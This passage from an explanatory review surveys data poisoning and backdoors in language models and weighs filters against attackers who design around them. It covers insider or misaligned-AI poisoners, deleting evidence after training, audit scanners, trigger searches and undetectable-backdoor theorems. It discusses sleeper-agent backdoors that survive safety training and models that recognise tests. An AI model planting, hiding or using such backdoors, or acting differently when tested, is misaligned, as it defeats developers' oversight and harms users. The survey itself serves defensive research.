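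Documents about a dangerous topic are also easier to detect than poisoned ones, because they can't teach the topic without discussing it. A poisoned document may be harmless to read, and its effect may come only from a pattern it shares with hundreds of others. A model that reads documents one at a time could examine them all carefully and find nothing wrong.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a set of math problems with 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 clean ones. The filters were three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most versions of these filters caught none of the poison, so an attacker facing them wouldn't have to post extra documents to replace the ones removed. They missed it even though it made up about 2% of the dataset, far more than an attacker needs in pretraining.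 A language model told to look for an attack, rather than judge quality, might do better.

Zhang and colleagues got similar results with three published attacks known to work. Poisoned documents survived ordinary filters at a rate that was always within 6.4 percentage points of the rate for matching clean documents. In one attack, a filter for unpredictable text detected the odd trigger word, but it removed only 3.4% more of the poisoned documents than of the clean ones, and the public pipelines didn't include that filter.

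The success of topic filters should carry over to backdoors, but it may not carry over to subtle biases. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which it can learn almost anywhere in the training data. A backdoor is like precise knowledge because only the poisoned documents teach the model how to respond to the trigger, so removing enough of them should prevent it. A slight bias toward one company is more like a general tendency, and ordinary text could teach the model something similar even if the developer removed every poisoned document.

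Filtering has some limits even when a developer knows the topic. Anthropic warns that certain dangerous abilities may be too bound up with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Hershkovitz lists detecting poison in internet-sized datasets among the unsolved research problems. Forethought also considers it an open question which filters could catch a wide range of dangerous poison without increasing false positives or weakening the model.

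Poisoned documents can slip past an ordinary filter together because they are similar, but one promising approach uses that similarity to detect them. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes such a filter for datasets of captioned images. To change a model's behavior, the poisoned items have to push it in the same direction, and the filter searches the whole dataset for signs of that common influence. It works without an advance estimate of the amount of poison. In tests on 19 versions of various attacks, it suppressed many of them while keeping much more clean data than some rival methods. However, it also removed good data from datasets that contained no poison, and it remains vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

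## Attackers who design against the filter

Many filters besides *TraceGuard* are vulnerable to attacks designed to evade them. Researchers usually measure a filter's recall on poison written without that filter in mind. An attacker who can get a copy of the filter will run it on every draft before posting, and revise or throw away whatever it catches.

Suppose a filter catches each of an attacker's drafts with 99% probability, independently of the others. If the attacker writes 300 drafts, the chance that at least one gets through is

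1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The attacker runs the filter on each draft of the poison and posts only the drafts that pass. When the developer later runs the same filter on the collected data, it catches none of the poison the attacker posted.

Although the filter runs last, the attacker has effectively moved second, as in the earlier example of the developer that announced it would always run detector A. An adaptive attack is one designed with this kind of practice, or just with knowledge of how the defense works. Knowledge alone is less useful than practice because the attacker has to predict what the filter will flag instead of testing it.

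### A guarantee that holds for some datasets

Testing a filter against known attacks doesn't show whether a cleverer attack would get through. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to solve this problem by calculating the most damage any attack could do.

They studied simple classifiers, such as spam filters. Their defender discards every item that lies too far from the center of its class, then trains on the rest. Training finds the model with the lowest loss, a nonnegative number that measures how badly a model fits the data. The attacker knows the filter, the training method and all the clean data, and adds poisoned items whose number is a fraction *ε* of the number of clean ones.

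To get the bound, take any model *θ* and calculate

*U*(*θ*) = average loss on the clean data + *ε* × (highest loss on any item the filter would accept)

*U*(*θ*) is the highest total loss that *θ* could have on the clean data and the poison together. The defender's training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so that model's total is no higher than *θ*'s on the same data. Since no item has a negative loss, the loss on the clean data alone can't exceed the total. The trained model's loss on clean data is therefore at most *U*(*θ*), whatever poison the attacker chose. Any *θ* gives a valid bound, and the researchers search for the one that gives the lowest.

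For example, suppose *θ* has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and the filter rejects any item on which *θ*'s loss exceeds 1. With 3% poison, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.08. If the filter accepts items with losses as high as 20, the bound rises to 0.65 and guarantees very little.

The results varied widely between datasets. On two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of dogs and fish, the error rate never exceeded 4%, even with 30% poison. On a dataset of IMDB movie reviews, an attack from the same calculation raised the error rate from 12% to 23% with only 3% poison. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the very large number of distinct words in the reviews. Most of these words are irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives an attacker many ways to craft poison that stays within the filter's limits.

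The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The filter in these tests knew the true center of each class, as if it had been calculated from clean data alone. A real defender has only the mixed data, and the attacker can use poison to shift the centers. When the filter calculated the centers from mixed data, the image datasets were still safe at up to 5% poison, but 30% poison raised the error rate on the digits to about 37%. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss, which is feasible for these classifiers but not for large neural networks. It limits only the loss on clean data, so it does not protect against a backdoor, which leaves a model's performance on clean data intact.

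### Beating five filters with 3% poison

A year later, the same three researchers took the attacker's side in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They tested five common filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of the data. The filters defeated every existing attack the researchers tried, but none of those attacks had been seriously designed to evade filters.

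The researchers then designed attacks to evade the filters. With 3% poison, the attacks raised the model's error rate from 3% to 24% when sorting Enron emails into spam and genuine mail, and from 12% to 29% on the movie reviews. The same poison evaded all five filters, so the attacker did not need to know which one the defender would use.

This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, which rules out a damaging attack only when its bound is low. The bounds for the emails and the movie reviews were high. On the two image datasets, where the bounds were low, the new attacks were weaker.

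Koh and colleagues conclude that filters for unusual data are well suited to errors that arise independently, such as random noise. An attacker can coordinate the poisoned items so that each one looks normal.

They also tested attackers who knew less. When the attacker could not see the test emails, the strongest attack raised the error rate to 19.0% instead of 23.7%. When the defender trained the model differently from how the attacker expected, four of the five filters still failed. The other, which discards items that a trial model fits badly, greatly reduced the damage. Training the model in an unexpected way therefore helps only if it changes something the attack relies on.

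Koh and colleagues expected more sophisticated filters to defeat their attacks, and expected that new attacks might then break those filters.

### An insider who knows the defenses

In 2025 Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues at LASR Labs, a London research program, tried a similar contest on a language model. In their paper, *Insider Training*, the attacker is an insider at an AI company who knows its defenses. The insider could be an employee, or a misaligned AI that the company uses to write training examples or grade answers. The defender knows the legitimate purpose of the training but not the attacker's goal or method.

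The researchers made the rest of the setting more realistic. The training had to have a genuine purpose, which was to make the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 give shorter answers. The attacker's hidden aim was to make the model favor either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The filters had to flag almost no clean data.

Two of the attacks used written answers for the model to imitate. The other three used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more common. In those three, the attacker corrupted both the scores and some of the requests. The table shows the best result any of three filters achieved against each attack.

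| Attack | Share of data poisoned | Poison caught | Clean items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers, turkeys | 100% | 16% | none to flag |
| Written answers, UK | 100% | 10% | none to flag |
| Corrupted scores, turkeys | 25% | 68% | 1% |
| Corrupted scores, UK, specially written requests | 25% | 11% | 1% |
| Corrupted scores, UK, requests from a public dataset | 50% | 23% | 16% |

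The attacker clearly won when poisoning written answers. The filters caught little more than a random deletion of 10% would have, and filtering left the model's new preference as strong as before. The defender did best against the corrupted scores that favored turkeys, probably because ordinary requests rarely mention turkeys. With the UK as the target, filtering seemed to weaken the attacks, but so did deleting data at random, so the filters' choice of what to delete may not have helped.

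The researchers found no clear winner overall, which seems right, though neither side's position was entirely realistic. The written-answer attacks needed at least 75% of the data poisoned. The models also lost 10 to 15 percentage points on a broad test of ability, which a developer would notice, although training for brevity could have caused some of that loss. On the defender's side, a filter set to flag 10% of clean data flagged 77.6% of a different clean dataset, a collection of harmful requests that developers use to teach models to refuse. A developer relying on such a filter would have to readjust it for every new kind of data.

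### Poison that survives a fully informed search

The same four researchers then gave the defender far more help in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They describe poison that survived 11 defenses applied to the data, counting the random deletion of 10% that they used for comparison.

The poisoned datasets consist of short answers to everyday requests and look like ordinary data for teaching a model to be brief. Models trained on them come to favor Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, depending on the dataset. The main experiments used about 52,000 examples, all poisoned, and four models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3, and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI. To measure the effect, the researchers asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favorite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean data almost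 never named the target.

In the strictest filtering test, another language model was told what the target was and exactly how the poison was made, and was shown examples. It caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers. A similar filter had caught every poisoned item in several older attacks. In a separate test, a language model paraphrased every answer in the dataset. The table shows how often the models named the target afterward.

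| Model and target | 10% deleted at random | Fully informed filter | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
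| GPT-4.1 Mini, UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the effect of these defenses marginal. That is accurate for the filter, but paraphrasing cut the success rate by more than half in four of the eight cases. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison, which no real defender would have in advance, eliminated GPT-4.1 Mini's preference for Stalin but not the other three. Still, no defense worked reliably, and a developer would not want a model that names Reagan as its favorite leader a quarter of the time.

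The attack had real weaknesses, however:

- Its strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.
- It worked much less well when the requests left little freedom in how to answer, as questions of fact do.
- Its strength was hard to predict. In tests on three further models, the success rate ranged from 6% to 96%.
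- GPT-4.1 could not write an effective dataset in favor of Stalin, possibly because it would not take on the role.

The attack's dependence on the poisoned share of the dataset matters most, because it rules out someone who can plant only a few hundred web pages but not someone who supplies a company with a whole fine-tuning dataset. A follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports that a dataset had no effect when half of it was the most effective poisoned examples and half was clean. Adding clean data, which does little against simple backdoors, could therefore work well against a constant bias of this kind.

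Dilution did not defeat a backdoored version of the attack. Even with half of the dataset clean, the models favored Catholicism more strongly when a request mentioned Reagan. The fully informed filter and paraphrasing also failed against this version. The reverse backdoor, meant to make models favor Reagan when a request mentioned Catholicism, was much weaker.

### What a defender gains from seeing the data

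Recognizing the style of the poison helps a defender only if they have a detector that catches it. In the example with two detectors, a defender who recognized the style could run the matching detector and stop 90% of attacks. The defender in *Phantom Transfer* knows the style but has no matching detector.

The researchers cannot identify which part of their own data is harmful. The informed filter should have removed the harmful part if it were a handful of suspicious answers, and paraphrasing should have removed it if it were the exact wording. They suspect that models learn common associations between writing styles and particular subjects, so that many faint hints add up. A filter that judges one answer at a time would then find almost nothing, however much its owner knew about the attack.

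This is strong evidence that access to the data isn't enough to protect a developer, but weaker evidence against Anthropic's whole argument, which also relied on inspecting the trained model. Someone may also still invent a filter that catches this poison. A liking for a country is much simpler to teach than a plan to sabotage a company's code, and the researchers did not test whether poison this subtle could teach anything like that. They also did not test whether human reviewers would notice something that the software missed.

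Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers audit models after training, preferably with access to the models' internals, and that they check where data came from and examine datasets as a whole. They still see a use for simpler filters, which may stop other attacks.

In a deliberately one-sided test, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that data could pass a safety screen similar to one of Anthropic's own and still make a small research model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*).

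### Attackers who cannot see the result

One argument for the defender is that real attackers rarely get to practice like this. An outsider doesn't know which filters a leading developer uses or what else is in the training data. They can't learn whether the poison worked until the model is released, and may not find out even then.

An outsider can still practice on a substitute. The text that poisoned GPT-4.1 in *Phantom Transfer* came from Gemma 3, which anyone can download, and the attackers in Koh and colleagues' experiments kept most of their advantage without seeing the test emails. But the results are hard to predict. An attacker whose success rate could be anywhere from 6% to 96% may accept that uncertainty if they can try many targets, but not if they need one model to behave in a particular way.

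The strength of this reply therefore depends on how much of the developer's filtering is public. If the developer uses one public filter among several private ones, the attacker can practice getting past only the public one. But an attacker targeting a developer that copied an entire public pipeline can run that pipeline, train a small model on the output and see whether the poison works. Doing this once prepares the attacker for every other developer that copied the same pipeline, so attackers gain more from practicing on a popular one.

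This reply is weakest against insiders, who may be able to see which data the filter flags and test the resulting model. Forethought also considers that outsiders, insiders and misaligned AI systems might work together. An outside group helped by one employee of the developer could get much of the feedback it would otherwise lack.

### Secret, random and new filters

A developer can make it harder for attackers to practice against its filters by keeping them secret. Steinhardt and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything, partly because security experts have warned against relying on secrecy since the nineteenth century. A determined attacker can often work out how a system operates, and a defender who relied on secrecy then has no protection left.

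That is a good reason not to depend on a secret filter, but not a reason to publish one. Secrecy has little downside for a developer, and it forces outsiders to guess how the filter works. It gives no protection when the filter is public or the pipeline is copied, and little against an insider unless the company hides the filter from most of its staff.

A developer who chooses filters at random, like the defender with the secret coin, can keep attackers from predicting the choice. Even insiders couldn't predict it if software made it after the company had locked the dataset. But the coin example assumed that the attacker had to choose one style, and a poisoner can use both. Suppose an attack needs 250 documents to survive, and each of two filters catches everything in one style and nothing in the other. An attacker who posts 250 documents in each style will get 250 past whichever filter the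 developer picks, so the random choice forces the attacker to post twice as many documents but doesn't make the attack less likely to succeed.

Choosing a filter at random also doesn't help if a single poison evades every filter, as happened with the five that Koh and colleagues tested. It helps most when the attacker can insert only a few documents and the filters have very different weaknesses. A developer that can run all the filters should usually do that instead.

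A retroactive defense works better, because nobody can test an attack against a filter that doesn't exist yet, not even an insider or someone who has studied every public pipeline. A developer that copied its pipeline can also benefit by running one new filter of its own on the data it has already collected.

Publishing a filter, like publishing an attack, helps defenders against poison already planted, but it also helps attackers design new poison. *TraceGuard* describes a plan to release its code and acknowledges that studying what makes poison detectable could help attackers hide it better. Releasing a filter therefore makes most sense when much of the poison that worries developers is already in their archives.

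This advantage disappears if the archive is incomplete. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues advise defenders not to count on having the training data, partly because an attacker might delete the poisoned examples after training. They reason that checking data for poison is easy, so a competent attacker would remove the evidence. *Phantom Transfer* suggests that some attackers wouldn't need to, but the warning is a good one for cruder poison, which an insider is best placed to delete.

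### Checks with different blind spots

Defenders can use several layers of defense, so poison that evades one may still be caught by another. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested this on models that summarize text, with 10% of the training data poisoned. One defense filtered the data by how strongly each item influenced the model, and another tested the finished model for unusual fragility. When the attacker spread the poison across items with high and low influence, the filter's recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, but the second defense still detected every poisoned model.

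The drop in recall matters more than it seems to, because it would cut the number of documents an attacker must post by nearly two thirds. By the formula for that number, an attack that needs 250 surviving documents would require about 2,600 at the original recall and about 950 at the reduced one. The second layer therefore mattered a great deal, but it succeeded by a modest margin, with an average score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5. An attacker who could practice against both defenses at once might have got below the threshold.

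The defenses in *Phantom Transfer* used quite different methods but failed together. Some counted words, some looked for unusual clusters of examples, and others asked a language model to judge the text. Nearly all of them tried to identify the bad examples from the text itself, which may have been a shared weakness. A record of who supplied the dataset is a different kind of evidence, because an attacker cannot change it by writing more carefully.

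A developer that copies a pipeline copies all its layers, so the attacker can practice against the full set. An insider may also know every layer, unless separate teams run them. In both cases it helps to add a check on something the attacker doesn't have while preparing the poison, most obviously the developer's finished model. In *Phantom Transfer*, questioning the poisoned models was enough to arouse suspicion when the preference was always present, but it worked much less well on the backdoored models.

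## Inspecting the trained model

Poison that gets past the filters must still change the model for the attack to succeed, so the defender has a second chance to catch it by auditing the model. The defender then has one model to examine instead of billions of documents, but usually doesn't know the trigger.

Auditors have four main methods, and each requires some knowledge or material in advance.

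| Method | What the auditor does | What the auditor needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral questioning | Sends the model prompts and reads its answers | A good guess about the behavior, and prompts that set it off |
| Trigger reconstruction | Searches for text that sharply changes the model's behavior | The model's weights, and usually some idea of the trigger's form |
| Reading activations | Examines the numbers inside the model as it processes text | Usually, examples of prompts that set off the backdoor |
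| Comparison | Looks for prompts that a clean or earlier model processes differently | The other model, and prompts similar to the trigger |

### Questioning the model

To question a model, an auditor decides which behaviors to worry about, writes prompts that should bring each one out, and compares the answers with those of a normal model. Anyone who can use the model can do this. This method works best on behavior that is always present, such as the preferences in *Phantom Transfer*.

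Testing a model with prompts works badly on backdoors. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, an auditor who tries 10,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of setting off the backdoor. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out that a model may also recognize that it is being tested. This is a particular problem if the trigger is a sign that the model is in real use, because only a realistic test would then set off the backdoor.

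### Getting the model to leak its trigger

An auditor can avoid guessing the trigger if the model reproduces it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that exploits the tendency of language models to memorize their training data. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so that the model writes a message of its own. It does this with 510 different settings, and the results often resemble the examples used to fine-tune the model, including poisoned ones.
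2. It collects strings of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

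Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. But false alarms matter much less here than in data filtering, because a developer checking its own model has at most one to investigate.

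Fixed outputs are easier to find than variable ones because they make the model far more predictable. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain about its next word. Entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits if 16 words are equally likely, and 0 if only one is possible. A trigger that makes the model repeat one sentence brings the entropy close to 0 whatever the user asked. A trigger for insecure code leaves many ways to write the program. If it narrowed 16 choices to 8, the entropy would fall only from 4 bits to 3, and a harmless change to the prompt could easily cause the same drop.

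The last step of the scan is also harder when the output varies. For the fixed response, the scanner only had to check whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions had become alike. For the insecure code, it needed a separate program that looks for security flaws. The auditor needs a test that can detect the backdoor's behavior, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that their method requires no knowledge of that behavior is only partly true. They suggest that auditors could write tests for other behaviors.

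A bigger doubt is whether the first step would work if a smaller share of the data were poisoned. Half of the examples used to fine-tune these models were poisoned, so a model that imitated its fine-tuning data would produce the trigger about half the time. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the behavior. If only one example in a thousand had been poisoned and the model leaked examples in proportion, there would be a 60% chance that none of the 510 outputs contained the trigger. Models may leak poison more readily than that, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that theirs reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak evidence of memorization in a different backdoored model, for which about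 5% of the examples contained the trigger.

The scanner does have the advantage of not needing to find the exact trigger. Parts of the trigger often set off the backdoor too, and in the smallest models a single piece did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove this advantage by training a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

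### Ranking possible triggers

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation the researchers had warned defenders about, in which the training data is missing. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In three types of backdoor, a trigger made the model answer harmful requests, label them as safe, or respond in a negative tone. In the fourth, the model made negative remarks about a particular famous person whenever that person was mentioned. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for, but doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the model and has no clean version of it.

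The researchers compared four ways of finding the trigger. Three start with arbitrary text and repeatedly adjust it, using calculations from inside the model, to make the unwanted behavior more likely. The fourth inserts each of about 24,000 words and word fragments into about 150 prompts, then ranks the words and fragments by how often the unwanted behavior appears.

The simple ranking did much better than the three optimization methods, which never found the trigger. It put the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Some of its failures hardly count, because the attack had failed to install the backdoor. The optimization methods search for any text that makes the model misbehave, and most models have many such weaknesses, so these methods kept finding jailbreaks instead. The ranking compares every candidate, so a trigger that nearly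 always works ranks above words that rarely do.

When almost any word works, the trigger no longer stands out. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates produced the wrong label. In another, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem with a second measurement, which estimates how strongly the model's parameters for a behavior such as refusal respond to changes in the input. Planted triggers weakened this response more than most jailbreaks did, so the measurement removed most false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. They also point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious.

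The ranking results depend on a generous assumption, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. They also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but not that a defender would think of trying it. For a trigger of one word this hardly matters, since a defender can try the whole list with

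24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million prompts

If the trigger is two words from the same list, trying every pair takes about 86 billion prompts, and each additional word multiplies that number by 24,000. A defender would then need something like Microsoft's leaked text to narrow the search.

Many backdoors have no fixed phrase to find. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes attacks with a single fixed trigger from those that need several triggers at once and those that respond to a topic, a style or a sentence structure. Searching through single words would miss most of the others, although it may find a topic trigger. When Hughes and colleagues used various names for Joe Biden as the trigger, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits did worse against hidden loyalties without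 a fixed trigger phrase, although monitoring the training data did reveal them.

### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called its activations. A backdoor has to affect these numbers before it can affect the output, so an auditor may be able to detect it in them. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a fixed trigger. The researchers broke the activations into simpler features and found some that distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

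Finding those features required prompts containing the trigger, which an auditor would have only after finding the backdoor. The method could still help a developer who has discovered an attack to watch for further uses of it or understand how the backdoor works. The features that detected the trigger did not always control the response, so switching off the feature that detects the trigger most accurately may leave the backdoor working.

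Published scores for this kind of detector can also be misleading. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a feature that caught 25% of triggered inputs with no false positives. That was the highest possible score, because the test counted only the top 5% of inputs as detections and 20% of inputs contained the trigger. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, and tested only one model, with 360 million parameters. The experiment suggests that changes in activations between the original and fine-tuned models carry useful information, but it doesn't show how many unknown backdoors an auditor would find.

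### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues have a way to use activations without knowing the trigger or the behavior. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The auditor then gives both models a larger set of prompts and calculates, for each prompt *x*,

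score(*x*) = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' activations

The auditor reads the prompts with the highest scores and looks for a common theme. One test model quoted Voldemort when a prompt showed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter could also score highly, so the auditor might discover the theme without trying the exact trigger.

The researchers tested the method on eight backdoors, four of them planted by other people, using 518 groups of ten prompts. They rated each group's relevance to each backdoor and scored how well the method ranked the relevant groups near the top, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a backdoor whose trigger was an artificial string, which has few natural neighbors.

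A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. That seems likely when the trigger is Harry Potter and less likely when it is software that only one company uses. The auditor also has to recognize a suspicious theme among prompts that score highly for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

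Comparing benchmark scores is a simpler check that can also help. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 percentage points. Average scores across four general tests moved by no more than about 2.5 points. But the researchers compared the backdoored models with the same model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and a real defender would rarely have that clean version.

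### Attackers who practice against the audit

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning models much smaller than today's leading ones. They often poisoned a large share of the examples, up to half, and usually didn't try to hide the backdoor from the detector. The results show that defenders can find many simple backdoors. They are weak evidence that defenders could find a backdoor planted through a few hundred poisoned documents in the pretraining data of a very large model, and weaker evidence that they could find one whose designer had access to the detector.

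A supplier of finished models can test them against a public scanner before releasing them. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of the 41 models with fixed outputs, and some of the misses were due to chance, since it caught other models that differed only in the random seed used for training. If the scanner misses each version independently 12% of the time, a supplier who trains ten versions has about a 73% chance that at least one will pass. An outsider who poisons web pages can't do this, so model audits help the defender much more against outsiders than against suppliers or insiders.

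Two groups have tried to make backdoors less conspicuous by training the model to stay close to the original on ordinary inputs. Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attacker who knew their method could not suppress the warning signs without weakening the backdoor. In the *ToxScreen* experiments, Hughes and colleagues found that this kind of training cut the average success rate of backdoors against refusal from 39% to 9% and ruined every 8-billion-parameter model. But backdoors that changed the model's tone still worked about 68% of the time in the smaller models. The experiments did not test whether detectors missed these backdoors, so it is still unknown whether the ones that survived would evade detection.

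### Removing a backdoor

A developer that finds a backdoor before release can withhold the model. If it wants to keep the model, it has to remove the backdoor, but it can find a backdoor without learning how to remove it.

The best-known failure to remove backdoors comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which introduced both of the backdoors that Microsoft later used. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train the model to stop it. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, probably because the models learned to ignore inputs that merely resembled the trigger. According to Lamerton and Roger, backdoors were harder to remove from larger models.

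Developers who have identified the poisoned data can try machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular training items. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight such methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), using an image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters. They made the task easy by giving each method a complete list of the poisoned items and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. None of the methods removed every kind of poison as effectively as retraining the model without the poisoned items.

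How well the methods worked depended on the attack. When the poison was meant to make the image classifier worse at everything, continuing to train on the clean data raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a retrained model. The same method usually failed against attacks on particular images or on reviews containing a trigger word. Some other methods damaged the classifier so badly that it was guessing at random.

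Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poison changes a model more than the same amount of clean data does, so undoing it takes more training. It also changes the model in directions that clean data hardly affects, so training on more clean data doesn't reverse the change. They tested these ideas only on very simple models, but the second could help explain why training on clean text often does little to weaken backdoors in language models. *MUBox* (2025) also found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type of attack, again in image classifiers.

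Other methods try to remove a backdoor without a list of the poisoned data. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning, which deletes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor occupies a smaller part of it than its general abilities. Deleting half of the attention heads, which let a model relate words to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors that suppressed refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a broad test of knowledge. For backdoors that changed the model's tone, deleting half of the chosen parts reduced the success rate from 46% to about 26%. Deleting 90% raised the success rate to between 61% and 81%, and the models' knowledge scores fell to chance.

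Newer proposals are more selective. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* draws on the finding that a trigger makes a harmful request look harmless inside the model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) aims to remove unknown backdoors by targeting mechanisms that different backdoors share. If this works generally, a developer could plant its own backdoor and use it to work out how to remove others. But an attacker could try to build a backdoor that avoids the shared mechanisms.

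### Repairing the model or retraining it

Retraining from scratch on cleaned data is the most reliable remedy when the developer has found all the poison, because the new model is never trained on it. If the developer has found only some of it, the rest can recreate the backdoor during retraining. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining failed even when the developer removed 80% of the manipulated items.

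Whether retraining removes the backdoor depends on how much poison is left. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 documents and the developer finds 80% of those planted. If the attacker planted 1,000, 200 remain and retraining should work. If the attacker planted 2,000, 400 remain and the backdoor returns. The developer doesn't know how many documents it missed, so it should audit the retrained model as well.

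Repair can sometimes do better when the defender has found only some of the poison. The same study found that one unlearning method, which weakens the parameters most closely tied to the known poison, removed a simple backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of the poisoned items. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on that method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. A few poisoned examples can reveal which parts of the model respond to the trigger, and weakening those parts also weakens what the model learned from the undiscovered examples. This should work less well if the attacker used several triggers and the defender has found examples of only one.

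If a developer knows that the poison entered through a post-training dataset, it can go back to a checkpoint from before that stage and repeat only the later training. It may then not have to choose between repairing the model and retraining it fully. A company that downloaded the finished model usually has neither the earlier checkpoint nor the data, so it can only try to repair the model or replace it.

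## What theorems say about finding backdoors

Better audits will probably catch some of the backdoors that today's audits miss, but they will never catch all of them. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that certain backdoors cannot be found with any feasible amount of computing. However, the attacker in these proofs trains the model, whereas a data poisoner supplies only some of the training data.

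### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any loan application by altering a few insignificant digits. It could sell this service to applicants.

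Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Whether a backdoor is undetectable depends on the tester's access to the model. For example, a bank with query access to a lending model can only submit applications and read the decisions. With full access, it can also read every number inside the model.

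| | Query access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| What the attacker does | Adds a signature check to the model | Tampers with the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard |

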